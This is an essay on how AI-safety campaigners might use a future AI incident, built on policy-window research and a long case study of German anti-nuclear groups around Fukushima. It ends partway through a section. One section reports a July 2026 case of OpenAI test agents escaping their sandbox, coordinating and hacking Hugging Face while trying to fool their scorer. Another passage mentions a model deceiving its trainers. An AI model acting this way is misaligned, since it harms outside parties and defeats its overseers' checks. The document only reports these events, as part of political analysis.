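# How advocacy groups prepare to act on a future AI incident

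## What an incident can and cannot do for a campaign

Groups that campaign for limits on artificial intelligence have spent years warning of harms that mostly have not happened yet. Some, such as PauseAI, want a halt to the development of more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time). Others are policy institutes and lobbying groups that seek narrower rules against catastrophic risk. Many people in both camps expect that an AI incident will eventually improve their chances of success. An incident here means an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, visibly comes close to causing it, or escapes its developers' control. Politicians who had ignored the subject would then have to address it, and a group that had already drafted a bill would be better placed than one that still had to write one.

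Oil spills, nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and floods have preceded new laws. Many other disasters led to no notable change, and political scientists have been trying to explain the difference since the 1980s.

### Focusing events and policy windows

Most of that work starts from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which the American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people working on US health and transport policy. Kingdon described policymaking as three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that the public and policymakers think need attention. The policy stream contains specialists' proposals, most of which fail. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections, pressure from organized interests and changes of personnel in government.

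When the three come together, a proposal that was politically impossible can pass. Kingdon called this short period a policy window. *Understanding policy change in flood risk management* (Penning-Rowsell, Johnson and Tunstall) stresses that windows are rare, close quickly as attention moves on, and often close with nothing done. Much depends on policy entrepreneurs, Kingdon's term for people who invest time in keeping an idea alive until a window opens and then promote it as the answer to whatever problem has just appeared.

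An incident acts mainly on the problem stream, by drawing attention to a subject people were ignoring. It does not produce a bill or change who sits in the legislature, though it may affect politics indirectly by shifting the public mood. Kingdon held that such events need accompaniment, meaning that they draw on problems and ideas already in circulation, including earlier events. A crash that might pass for a fluke on its own looks like part of a trend when it closely follows another. In his transport interviews, every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a DC-10 crashed in Chicago that year and two aircraft collided over San Diego late the year before.

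Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist, wants to limit it to disasters. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) restates his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is rare, does harm or suggests greater harm to come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. The last condition matters to campaigners because it leaves officials and industry little time to settle on an explanation before the public hears the news. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell how much attention an event has focused until afterwards, and he looks at roughly the two years that follow.

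### Trigger events

Activists have their own theory, which is more about mass movements than legislatures. Bill Moyer, an American organizer who had worked in the civil rights and anti-nuclear movements, set out the Movement Action Plan in the 1980s. It describes eight stages of a successful movement. During the first three, small groups document the problem, show that official channels have failed, and build local networks while discontent grows. The fourth stage, "take-off", begins with a trigger event, a shocking and widely publicized incident that changes how the public sees the problem and sets off sudden mass participation. The trigger can be an accident, such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, or a deliberate act.

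In Moyer's scheme, whether an incident sets off a mass movement depends largely on the groundwork laid in the early stages. The arrest of Rosa Parks in December 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat set off the Montgomery bus boycott, but police in the same city had arrested Claudette Colvin for the same refusal nine months earlier and no boycott followed. Moyer also warned that in the fifth stage, after take-off, many activists see that policy has not changed and conclude that they have lost, even as public opinion is moving toward them.

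In *This Is an Uprising* (2016), Mark and Paul Engler call the period after a trigger event the "moment of the whirlwind", when more people may turn up in a week than in the preceding years. The Englers think that movements can prolong such moments and sometimes provoke them, but that the energy fades unless an organization can keep the newcomers involved.

An incident can be a focusing event, a trigger event, or both. Legislators may hold hearings when there are no protests, and protests also happen without hearings. Moyer and the Englers were generalizing as practitioners, mostly from movements that people remember, and they did not count the shocks that led to no protests.

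### How often crises change policy

Research on natural disasters casts doubt on the assumption that enough harm produces reform by itself. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years. Countries that suffered more disasters, or worse ones by deaths, economic losses and people affected, generally did not go on to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. This held after the researchers allowed for income, the type of hazard and how good a country's policies were at the start. Other cross-country data do show some association, so the question remains open. Natural disasters are also an imperfect guide to AI incidents, because AI systems are built by companies, which regulators can order to stop.

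This may be partly because attention and policy respond to different things. Galanis et al. (2026) describe an "attention–policy translation failure" in climate disasters. A flood or wildfire can raise voters' demand for action while also shifting priorities and using up the money that action would need. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an older explanation, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) reviews. They argued that a settled group, which they called a policy monopoly, often controls both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. Policy can stay the same for decades until that group loses control. When crises do bring change, it ranges from marginal adjustment to radical redesign, according to Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026).

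The evidence suggests that a crisis is more likely to speed up old ideas than to create new ones. *'Signals' from pre-crisis discourse* (Penning-Rowsell, Johnson and Tunstall, 2006) draws on a project that followed British flood policy from 1953, using documents and interviews with "policy movers". The project covered four of the most serious floods in England and Wales in fifty years. The researchers came to prefer the word "catalytic" to "focusing", because in their view a major flood accelerates issues that are already under way, or dormant but potent. Local floods leave the existing arrangements in place, but a flood of national importance brings in people who had taken no interest before, and with them more ideas and more argument about what the problem is.

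The British floods of summer 2007 only partly fit the pattern in which an incident creates an opening for an old demand. Rogers-Wright (2013), in *Rethinking the Spaces and Institutions of Flood Governance*, studied Hull, where flooding closed 91 of the city's 99 schools. A former head of the Environment Agency said he had told ministers for years to spend more on flood risk. But the floods also taught people something new, because planners had thought of Hull as at risk from the river and the sea, and the main hazard was rainwater that the drains could not carry away. The government ordered an independent review, and the Flood and Water Management Act followed in 2010.

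American cases show the advantage of having proposals ready. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and Birkland points out that many, if not most, of its provisions had been on the political right's wish list for years. The commission to investigate what had gone wrong was not set up until more than a year after the attacks. In aviation security, Congress addressed the two weaknesses the hijackers had exploited, which were screening that let small weapons through and unlocked cockpits. But specialists also used the occasion to revive proposals on bomb detection and checks for airport workers, which had little to do with how the hijackers got in.

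The limits on what a legislature can do narrow the options further. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, music, lax parenting and underfunded youth programs. Congress legislated on harsher penalties and on money for school security and violence prevention, which were among the few politically feasible tools the federal government had.

Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and the contrast between the last two is the most relevant to AI. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, television showed oiled birds on a wild coast. Environmental groups testified in Congress more often than before and referred to the spill by name, while oil company representatives testified less often and preferred to talk about spills in general. Three Mile Island produced no such pictures,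 because although the reactor core partly melted, the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed no one. The nuclear industry went to Congress willingly to argue that its layers of protection had worked. Baumgartner and Jones date the collapse of the industry's political support to 1974, five years before the accident that many people believe ended the growth of American nuclear power. Countries drew different conclusions from the Fukushima accident in 2011.

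These cases persuaded Birkland that a disaster at first multiplies explanations, and that the range shrinks later as attention fades and politicians discard what they cannot pass. He used to think that a disaster clarifies its own causes and so narrows the debate. If his new view is right, those who want change must get their proposals in early, while defenders of the status quo can delay or object that it is wrong to legislate in haste. Birkland offers this as a hypothesis for others to test, and he admits that scholars in his field tend to study areas where disasters are common, which may make the theory look stronger than it is.

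### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

AI campaigners now have an incident of their own to compare with these. In July 2026, AI agents escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity and hacked into Hugging Face, an American company. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes the company's platform as a vast open repository of AI models and datasets. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI research prototype. Two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of those agents joined the attack. Hugging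 Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, found on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21. In a statement to Fortune, an OpenAI spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's admission. Casey Newton took a gloomier view the following week in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which described the attack as the first publicly known case of its kind and complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. The facts were also still emerging. According to early reports, the agents had stolen the answers to their test. In fact, they could already produce the answers and had mainly been trying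 to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, but this became widely known only on August 26, when OpenAI and the two outside organizations published their findings.

This was a potential focusing event by Birkland's definition. It was rare, it suggested greater harm to come, and most officials learned of it when everyone else did. But it had no visible victims, which makes it closer to Three Mile Island than to the *Exxon Valdez*, and someone could likewise say that nothing very bad happened.

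### The case against counting on warning shots

A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that persuades people a larger danger is real. More than a year before the Hugging Face attack, Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, published the best-known criticism of the idea from inside the movement, *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (Elmore, 2025). She was answering colleagues who had told her that all they could do was hope for a warning shot. She argues, partly on moral grounds, that the purpose of the work is to prevent disasters and that a campaigner who looks forward to one has lost sight of it.

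Elmore imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has calculated that this would minimize cost and suffering. The news would come out one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a bad software update, and lawyers would offer other theories to protect their clients. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public would have moved on, and some of those still following the story would want to argue about end-of-life care. She expects this kind of confusion by default. She thinks an event can work as a warning shot only if people already know that such an event would confirm the danger, recognize it quickly when it happens, and see what to do next.

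The founder of PauseAI US gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She knew enough linguistics and computer science to have a view on what a machine that could converse would mean, and within months of seeing one she had left her job and started the group. She says she had done most of the thinking beforehand. Her counterexample is an experiment in which an Anthropic model deceived its trainers. AI safety researchers had long said that such a result would be a reason to stop everything, but when it came they argued over whether it was the result they had meant. She therefore advises teaching the public a general outlook on AI danger rather than specific scenarios, which people mistake for predictions.

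A reader's comment beneath Elmore's essay quotes an objection by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot has promised only to be convinced by whatever turns out to be convincing. And because nothing terrible happens in a near miss, people can always cite it as evidence of safety, as some do when they use the close calls of the Cold War to argue that nuclear war was never likely. This is a good objection to the term, but it applies less to the study of events, because Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event rests almost entirely on what happened and leaves the effect on opinion as a question to investigate.

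Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a halt to the race towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, warn in a supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, that the public may draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. A disaster that people survive would come from a weaker AI than the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear most. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, companies could argue that better AI was needed for defense. They also cite COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about research that makes viruses more dangerous, and nobody could rule out a laboratory leak, yet such research was still largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025.

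None of these writers concludes that campaigners should ignore incidents. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to act on the evidence that already exists and to be ready in case a clearer warning comes. Elmore holds that a movement's gains from an event will be proportional to the work it did beforehand. Preparing for an incident means doing that work without wanting the incident, as a hospital rehearses for a train crash, whereas hoping for one means leaving the work undone in the belief that the incident will make it unnecessary. Groups that don't prepare can also miss an opportunity. After one bout of British flooding, a blogger for the charity Oxfam asked in *Have we just squandered a good crisis* why climate campaigners had no planned response to a disaster they had long predicted. In practice, preparing and hoping can be hard to separate, since a group that has spent its budget getting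 ready for an incident has some reason to want one. A fair test is whether the work would have been worth doing if no incident ever came. Explaining the risk to the public easily passes that test, but holding back a proposal until the right disaster comes along does not.

Elmore emphasizes preparing the public, but in the historical cases the people who were prepared were in government. The Patriot Act passed without the public having studied surveillance law. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States answered September 11 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do that. In both cases, a few people in government had a plan and used the opportunity to carry it out. AI campaigners are mostly outside government, so they would first have to find such people.

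## What German anti-nuclear groups had ready before Fukushima

On March 10, 2011, the German anti-nuclear movement was mostly outside government and had just suffered its worst defeat in years. A law in force for ten weeks, passed by Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and Free Democrats, had extended the operating lives of all 17 German reactors. On March 11 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan, and three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down. On March 12 tens of thousands of Germans formed a human chain from a nuclear plant to Stuttgart. Two weeks later organizers counted 250,000 people at demonstrations in four cities.

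Jochen Stay, a founder of the campaign group .ausgestrahlt, thought the timing of the accident had been lucky for the movement. In the summer of 2011, he wrote in .ausgestrahlt's *Wir machen Geschichte* (2011) that if the reactors had melted down in 2007, probably hardly anything would have happened in Germany. In his view, the big protests of the previous two years had created a dense network that could act at once. The group's newsletters from before the accident are a good check on this because they were written without hindsight.

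### Organizations and local groups

.ausgestrahlt had existed only since 2008. In June 2009 it had three employees, three interns and three small rooms in Hamburg, and didn't know how long donations would pay for them. By the winter of 2010–11, according to .ausgestrahlt's *Den Atomausstieg in die Hand nehmen* (2011), up to 14 people were sharing 50 square meters. The group was making temporary jobs permanent, hiring another campaigner and preparing to move to a larger office in mid-February. It printed 50,000 copies of its newsletter and also sent out an email newsletter. When someone wanted to start a local group, .ausgestrahlt offered to email an invitation to the addresses it had in that area.

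Larger organizations worked alongside .ausgestrahlt. BUND, the German branch of Friends of the Earth, and Greenpeace had many members but also other campaigns to run. Campact specialized in online petitions, and Beyond Nuclear's *German anti-nuclear activists planning huge protest rally* (2010) describes it as the lead organizer of that September's protest in Berlin. From mid-2009, Campact and .ausgestrahlt together collected 222,000 signatures against longer reactor lifetimes. These organizations were used to cooperating. The 2008 protest call in .ausgestrahlt's *Auf nach Gorleben!* came from BUND, the doctors' organization IPPNW, the anti-globalization network attac, the Green and Left parties, a local branch of the Social Democrats and many others.

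Local groups were much older. The government wanted to bury highly radioactive waste in a salt dome at Gorleben, in the Wendland, a rural part of Lower Saxony. Trains already brought waste to a nearby storage hall in casks called Castors. By autumn 2011, people there had been resisting for more than 34 years, according to .ausgestrahlt's *Rundbrief 14* (2011). Each train gave them and outside supporters a reason to practice.

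Smaller groups kept going with few resources. Hans-Günter Werner, a pastor, had joined a vigil at the Brokdorf plant on the sixth of every month since August 1986. At first the protesters blocked the gates, until most of them had several court cases and the public lost interest. Werner's congregation carried on, and vigil number 295 was due in February 2011. He called the group the pilot light of the resistance, because it could quickly mobilize people whenever something bigger came up. Other groups had lapsed and had to be restarted, including the one in Freiburg, which resumed only in April 2010.

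### Experts, a party and a smiling sun

The movement also had its own experts. Scientists and lawyers close to the protests against a planned reactor at Wyhl founded the Öko-Institut in Freiburg in 1977. Its 1980 study of how West Germany could prosper without oil and uranium popularized the word *Energiewende*, or energy transition. By 2011, opponents of nuclear power could draw on three decades of work on how to replace it.

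The groups also had details on individual reactors. In the winter newsletter, Cornelia Ziehm, a lawyer at the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, said that no German plant could withstand the deliberate crash of a large airliner, that Brunsbüttel had an outdated emergency power system, and that Biblis A lacked an external emergency control room. She thought state regulators could demand expensive upgrades immediately if safety required them. The group .ausgestrahlt had already put an interactive safety check of German plants online, which it advertised in *120 km Menschenkette im Norden* (2010). When the federal Reactor Safety Commission spent weeks reviewing the plants after Fukushima, .ausgestrahlt said that looking at its website would have been quicker.

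The Green Party grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement and governed with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005, which made it a valuable but awkward ally. In 2001 its environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, advised people against joining protests because the government now had an agreement with industry. Ten years later the Freiburg group still didn't want to be used by any party, but with the Greens in opposition, the party and the movement could march together again.

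The movement already had a well-known symbol, a smiling red sun with the words "Atomkraft? Nein danke" ("Nuclear power? No thanks"), which Danish activists had created in 1975. .ausgestrahlt sold it on flags, stickers and lanterns, and as a steel stencil for decorating cappuccinos. According to Stay, the sun was already becoming popular again before the accident.

### A demand that had already been law

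In 2002 the Social Democrats and Greens had written a phase-out of nuclear power into law, with the power companies' agreement. Each reactor had a quota of electricity it could still generate, and the last was expected to close by about 2022. Opponents of the later extension of reactor lifetimes could point to this law, and reversing the extension would mostly mean restoring it.

Many activists thought it was a bad law. Nine years after the agreement with the companies, only two of 19 reactors had closed, according to .ausgestrahlt's *Rundbrief 6* (2009). Companies also stretched their quotas. In early 2010 EnBW ran its Neckarwestheim 1 reactor at a quarter of its capacity, hoping the government would grant an extension before the quota ran out. The Social Democrats and Greens wanted to go back to the old arrangement, but Elke Brandes of the Freiburg group said this was not enough. The movement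 had a moderate demand that large parties supported and a stronger one of its own, to close the plants much sooner.

### How the extension brought people back

People began protesting again before the government had decided anything. On September 5, 2009, three weeks before a federal election, 50,000 people protested in Berlin, by .ausgestrahlt's own count. Dieter Rucht, a political scientist who studies social movements, told .ausgestrahlt the following spring that reopening the question had alarmed people who had fought for a phase-out for years and believed they had won. He added that a majority against nuclear power achieves little by itself, because governments often ignore majorities, but that parties become nervous when an issue might lose them an election.

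On April 24, 2010, protesters formed a 120-kilometer human chain through Hamburg between the Brunsbüttel and Krümmel nuclear plants. .ausgestrahlt and its partners divided the route into ten sections and assigned regions of Germany to them, sending Berliners to Elmshorn and people from Bremen to Glückstadt. Anyone could book a bus online without financial risk. Junge Welt's *Aktionen* (2010) reported three special trains and more than 200 buses. Organizers counted 120,000 people in the chain, and .ausgestrahlt's *Schwarz-Gelb macht nur Müll* put the day's total at 140,000, including protests at Biblis and Ahaus.

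In September 2010 the coalition agreed to let the seven oldest reactors run for eight more years and the other ten for 14 more. The Gorleben citizens' initiative attacked these terms in Gorleben Rundschau's *Schwarz-Gelb macht nur Müll* (2010). Nearly 100,000 people protested in Berlin on September 18, according to Schlench's *Fast 100.000 Atomkraftgegner demonstrieren in Berlin* (2010). Another 50,000 protested in Munich, according to the activist account *Hands-on action to stop nuclear power in Germany*.

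Parliament then passed the extension. German protest movements usually collapse at this point, and Stay gave the examples of the emergency laws of the 1960s, the nuclear missiles of the 1980s and the welfare cuts of 2004. The environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, expected the same this time, according to Gorleben Rundschau (2011). But on November 6, about 50,000 people came to Dannenberg to protest against a Castor train. By the organizers' count, it was the largest demonstration the Wendland had seen. Thousands then blocked the route for days while .ausgestrahlt ran a press office around the clock.

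Most of these figures come from the organizers and could be too high. On October 23, people demonstrated at about 120 places along possible Castor routes. The movement's own figures for that day differ, with .ausgestrahlt reporting more than 20,000 people and *Hands-on action* about 16,000. The activist group contratom, in *2010 was the year of the anti-nuclear movement in Germany*, gives more than 360,000 protesters for the whole year. This total is about the sum of the individual turnouts, so it probably counts people who went to several protests more than once.

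None of this stopped the extension. That winter, Stay thought the government was extremely unlikely to reopen the law before the 2013 election, so .ausgestrahlt turned to individual reactors, which state regulators could make unprofitable by demanding upgrades. Stay named seven old ones whose owners already had doubts about the costs. All seven were among the eight that closed for good in 2011, but they were mostly the country's oldest reactors, so the government could easily have chosen them without his list.

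### The first two weeks

The 45-kilometer human chain on March 12 took place a day after the earthquake, but it had been in the newsletter for weeks. Pato (2011), in *Mobilisations against Nuclear Power Plants*, called the timing "a sad coincidence". .ausgestrahlt wanted the chain to influence the March 27 state election in Baden-Württemberg, since the next state government would regulate two nuclear plants and control EnBW. The organizers reused the model from the year before, with partner regions, special trains and a separate office in Stuttgart. They counted 60,000 people, while the broadcaster DW reported more than 40,000.

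The vigils were a new idea, but they relied on an existing routine of Monday protests. Heilpraxisnet's *Bundesweite Aktionen für den Atomausstieg in ganz Deutschland geplant* (2011) reported that on Sunday, March 13, .ausgestrahlt, Greenpeace and others called for vigils on Monday evening. Groups in more than 60 towns were already holding walks, vigils and other actions against nuclear power every Monday, and planned to continue until at least the end of April. The slogan, "Fukushima ist überall" ("Fukushima is everywhere"), adapted one that protesters had used after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

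.ausgestrahlt reported that summer that 110,000 people had attended 450 vigils on March 14. In .ausgestrahlt's *Zehn Jahre nach dem Super-GAU* (2021), Stay wrote that there were vigils in 253 places. Both figures could be right if some towns held several vigils, but the group did not explain the difference. Even the lower figure is about four times the number of towns with Monday actions, so the existing groups cannot have organized all the vigils. People were registering new ones almost by the minute, and a week later there were 726, with 140,000 participants.

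The demonstrations of March 26 in Berlin, Hamburg, Cologne and Munich depended most on staff and experience. .ausgestrahlt and its partners had two weeks to organize all four, while the Monday vigils continued and 95,000 people attended other protests in 18 cities. .ausgestrahlt expanded its team to more than 20 people at short notice and was relieved that it had already moved out of its old 50-square-meter space, where this would have been difficult. Organizers counted 250,000 people at the four demonstrations. *Anti-nuclear demonstrations in Germany*, by the picture agency dpa Picture-Alliance, gives the total as "up to 250,000" and calls these the largest protests against nuclear power in Germany yet.

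Before Fukushima, groups had also planned 15 demonstrations at nuclear sites across the country for April 25, the day before the 25th anniversary of Chernobyl. About 140,000 people took part in that day's marches and demonstrations.

### Preparing for an accident and preparing for other fights

Very little of this was preparation for an accident. The early 2011 program of .ausgestrahlt covered the state election, waste trains, electricity customers and the Chernobyl anniversary, none of which depended on a reactor accident. Stay's recollections don't suggest an undisclosed plan either. He remembers emotional chaos and horror at having been right, and says the group had to get over its shock quickly and work out what to do. It chose vigils because people could mourn the victims in Japan and also tell the government to close Germany's reactors.

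The movement had deliberately prepared the argument that such an accident could happen. In *Rundbrief 4* (2009), the group .ausgestrahlt used the anniversaries of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to ask how safe current reactors were. In December 2010, young volunteers in Hamburg put up a gravestone outside a customer center of the power company Vattenfall and lit candles for the victims of an imaginary accident at Krümmel. More than 50 people joined each of the first two events, and fewer joined the third. The volunteers wanted Vattenfall's customers to change suppliers, but they also asked passers-by to imagine a German accident, three months before the real one in Japan. This is close to Elmore's recommendation to teach people beforehand what an event would mean.

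The people, offices, buses and habits of cooperation came from the fight over reactor lifetimes. This supports part of Stay's claim about 2007. In that year .ausgestrahlt did not exist and the Freiburg group was inactive, so a response as fast as that of March 2011 would have been much harder. But Stay had an interest in giving the movement credit, and the old phase-out law was still in force in 2007, so opponents would have had no recent defeat to reverse. Better organization and a fresh grievance both came from the extension of reactor lifetimes, so their effects cannot be separated using the newsletters.

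## Why the same accident changed policy in Germany but not in Japan or France

News of the Fukushima accident reached every nuclear country at the same time, but few of them had a protest movement as active as Germany's. Comparing their responses is one way to check how much the German groups' preparations mattered. Hockenos (2011), in *Germany's nuclear endgame*, attributed Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power to the movement's "enduring vitality". Others attributed it to Merkel's fear of losing an election, or to a nuclear industry already in decline. Japan is an obvious comparison because the accident happened there, and France because it relied on nuclear power more than any other country.

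### Germany: a moratorium, then a law

On March 14, 2011, three days after the earthquake, Merkel suspended reactor lifetime extensions for three months. In *Why Do Junctures Become Critical?*, Rinscheid, Eberlein and colleagues (2019) quote her as saying that something considered impossible by all scientific standards had happened in a highly developed country, and that this changed the situation. The government then took the seven oldest reactors off the grid. An eighth, Krümmel, was already out of service.

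On March 22 Merkel announced an Ethics Commission to advise on the future of energy supply. Its 17 members included churchmen, professors and the head of a chemical company, but nobody from the companies that ran the reactors. Five days later her Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed since 1953. The Greens more than doubled their share of the vote there, to 24 percent, and Winfried Kretschmann became the first Green to lead a German state. On May 30 the commission recommended that Germany give up nuclear power within a decade. On June 30 the Bundestag agreed by 513 votes to 79. The law kept the eight reactors closed and set a closing date for each of the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

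The government had improvised the moratorium, and courts later ruled that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully when it closed the Biblis plant under it. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out law but required compensation for some of the owners' losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion. The closing dates did not change until Russia invaded Ukraine, when the government let the last three reactors run for a few extra months, until April 15, 2023. No German power reactor has run since, although Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2025, has called the exit a strategic mistake.

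### Japan: a goal that lasted five days

In 2010 the Japanese government planned to build 14 more reactors and get 53 percent of the country's electricity from nuclear power by 2030. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had also supported nuclear power, but on July 13, 2011, he told a press conference that the accident had changed his mind and that Japan should aim for a society without nuclear power stations. His party was divided, and the opposition was trying to remove him from office. He got a law supporting renewable energy through parliament but resigned before he could establish a plan for closing reactors.

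Mass protest came later in Japan than in Germany. By May 2012 every Japanese reactor had stopped for inspection. When Kan's successor, Yoshihiko Noda, approved the restart of two reactors at Ohi, crowds gathered outside his office every Friday. On July 16 organizers counted 170,000 people at a rally in Tokyo, while the police counted 75,000. The government had also invited public comments on its energy options, and nearly nine in ten of the roughly 89,000 replies favored having no nuclear power. On September 14 ministers announced a goal of zero nuclear power in the 2030s. Japan's largest business associations lobbied against it, and on September 19 the cabinet declined to adopt the plan as policy, promising only to take it into account.

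In December the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party won a general election by a wide margin. It received fewer party-list votes than when it lost in 2009, so the result was hardly an endorsement of nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power had split their votes among several parties, including one less than a month old. The first reactor to pass new safety rules restarted at Sendai in August 2015. In January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the 15th in the country to return to service.

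Even so, nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of Japan's electricity in 2024, down from 26 percent in 2010. Owners have permanently closed 21 of the country's 54 reactors, more reactors than Germany had. Six of these were at Fukushima Daiichi. Many of the others were too old to be worth upgrading to the standards of the regulator that Noda's government set up in September 2012. .ausgestrahlt had planned to use much the same method against old German reactors.

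### France: a target without a timetable

French officials treated the accident as a technical problem that better safety preparation could solve. Nuclear power supplied about three quarters of the country's electricity, and the state owned about 85 percent of EDF, the company that ran the reactors. France's protest movement borrowed from Germany's. On the first anniversary of the accident, it formed a human chain between Lyon and Avignon. Organizers counted 60,000 people, the same number as in the chain to Stuttgart a year earlier.

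In France, change came through bargaining between parties. On November 15, 2011, the Socialists and Greens signed an electoral pact to cut the nuclear share of electricity to 50 percent by 2025 and to close 24 of the country's 58 reactors. The Socialist candidate for president, François Hollande, kept the 50 percent target but promised to close only one plant, Fessenheim, in his first term. He won in May 2012. Parliament wrote the target into law in August 2015 but did not list the reactors to be closed. All 58 were still in service when Hollande left office in 2017.

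Emmanuel Macron's government first moved the target to 2035. It closed Fessenheim in 2020, but in February 2022 Macron announced plans for six new reactors, and in June 2023 parliament repealed the target. The government's February 2026 energy plan kept the six reactors. The French Greens had obtained a promise from a larger party, much as the German Greens did when they entered government in 1998. But the German laws of 2002 and 2011 set a limit for each reactor, while the French law set a percentage for a year in which Hollande would no longer be president. He could therefore support it without closing any reactors.

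### Italy: signatures collected before the accident

Italian opponents of nuclear power had finished their formal preparations before March 2011. Italy had closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, but Silvio Berlusconi's government had passed laws to build new ones. In 2010 Italy of Values, a small opposition party, collected signatures for a referendum to repeal those laws. The Constitutional Court allowed the referendum in January 2011. Its prospects were poor because the result would count only if more than half of the electorate voted, and no referendum had reached that turnout since 1995.

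After the accident, the Italian government suspended its nuclear plans for a year, then repealed the main provisions so that there would be nothing left to vote on in the referendum. Berlusconi admitted in April that he wanted public opinion to calm down so that Italy could return to nuclear power later. The Court of Cassation applied the referendum question to the new text, and the vote went ahead on June 12 and 13. Turnout was about 55 percent, and 94 percent of voters rejected nuclear power.

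The signatures had forced a vote that Berlusconi could not put off. Without them he could probably have kept his one-year pause and waited, as he had said he wanted to. Other questions on the same ballot also contributed to the turnout. A much larger campaign had collected 1.4 million signatures for two questions on water privatization, and another question concerned a law that shielded Berlusconi from trial. Italy also had no working reactors, so a vote against nuclear power would not close any plants. In 2025 Giorgia Meloni's government moved to reverse the result by approving a bill to allow nuclear power again.

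When the vote comes later, the proposal can fail, as it did in Switzerland. The Swiss Greens started their initiative after the accident, but people did not vote on it until November 2016. In Rinscheid's surveys, support fell from 61 percent in mid-October to 50 percent in early November, and only 45.8 percent voted in favor. Rinscheid argues that power companies and their political allies can win such campaigns by persuading voters that changing course is riskier than the status quo. But the Swiss proposal was also harder to accept than the Italian one, because it would have closed working reactors on fixed dates. In 2017 Swiss voters approved a law against building new reactors.

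### The countries side by side

The table shows where the four countries stood when the accident happened and in the months after it.

| | Germany | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement** | Large and recently mobilized | Strong in some localities, weak nationally until 2012 | National network, smaller protests | Weak as a national movement, but with a referendum pending |
| **Green party** | In opposition; had governed 1998–2005 | None of any size in parliament | In opposition; in government 2012–14 | Out of parliament since 2008 |
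| **Next major vote** | State election after 16 days | General election after 21 months | Presidential election after 13 months | Referendum after three months |
| **Phase-out law** | Passed in 2002, weakened in 2010 | None | None | Reactors closed after the 1987 vote; new laws allowed a return |
| **State and industry** | Private utilities; looser ties than in Japan | Very close ties | State controlled the operator | State held a large stake in the main utility |
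| **Nuclear share of electricity, 2010** | 23% | 26% | About 75% | None |
| **Opinion before** | Two thirds against longer lifetimes | Little national opposition | Divided | Divided |
| **Opinion after** | More skeptical, including among government supporters | Large majority for less nuclear power by 2012 | Divided; results varied with the question | 94% of referendum voters against |

Unlike Japan, Germany had an earlier phase-out law to return to, a large party that would gain from public anger, and an election within weeks of the accident. Dependence on nuclear power cannot explain why the two countries diverged, because they relied on it to a similar degree, although it probably helps to explain why France didn't change its policy. Public opinion after the accident doesn't explain the difference between Germany and Japan well either.

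### What the comparative studies found

The studies disagree about which of these differences mattered. Rinscheid (2015), in *Crisis, Policy Discourse, and Major Policy Change*, compared Germany and Japan and concluded that a crisis can cause a major shift when a minority coalition has already put forward alternatives, which he called "anchors". If nearly everyone in a policy field already agrees before the crisis, those in charge face little pressure and make only small adjustments.

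Rinscheid and three co-authors then added Canada. They coded 1,956 statements about nuclear power from 558 newspaper articles, recording the speaker and position of each, and mapped which politicians, companies and groups shared positions. Before the accident, opponents of nuclear power outnumbered supporters in the German debate. In Japan, almost everyone quoted was in favor, and the most common topic was exporting reactors. Canada had little debate, and supporters dominated it.

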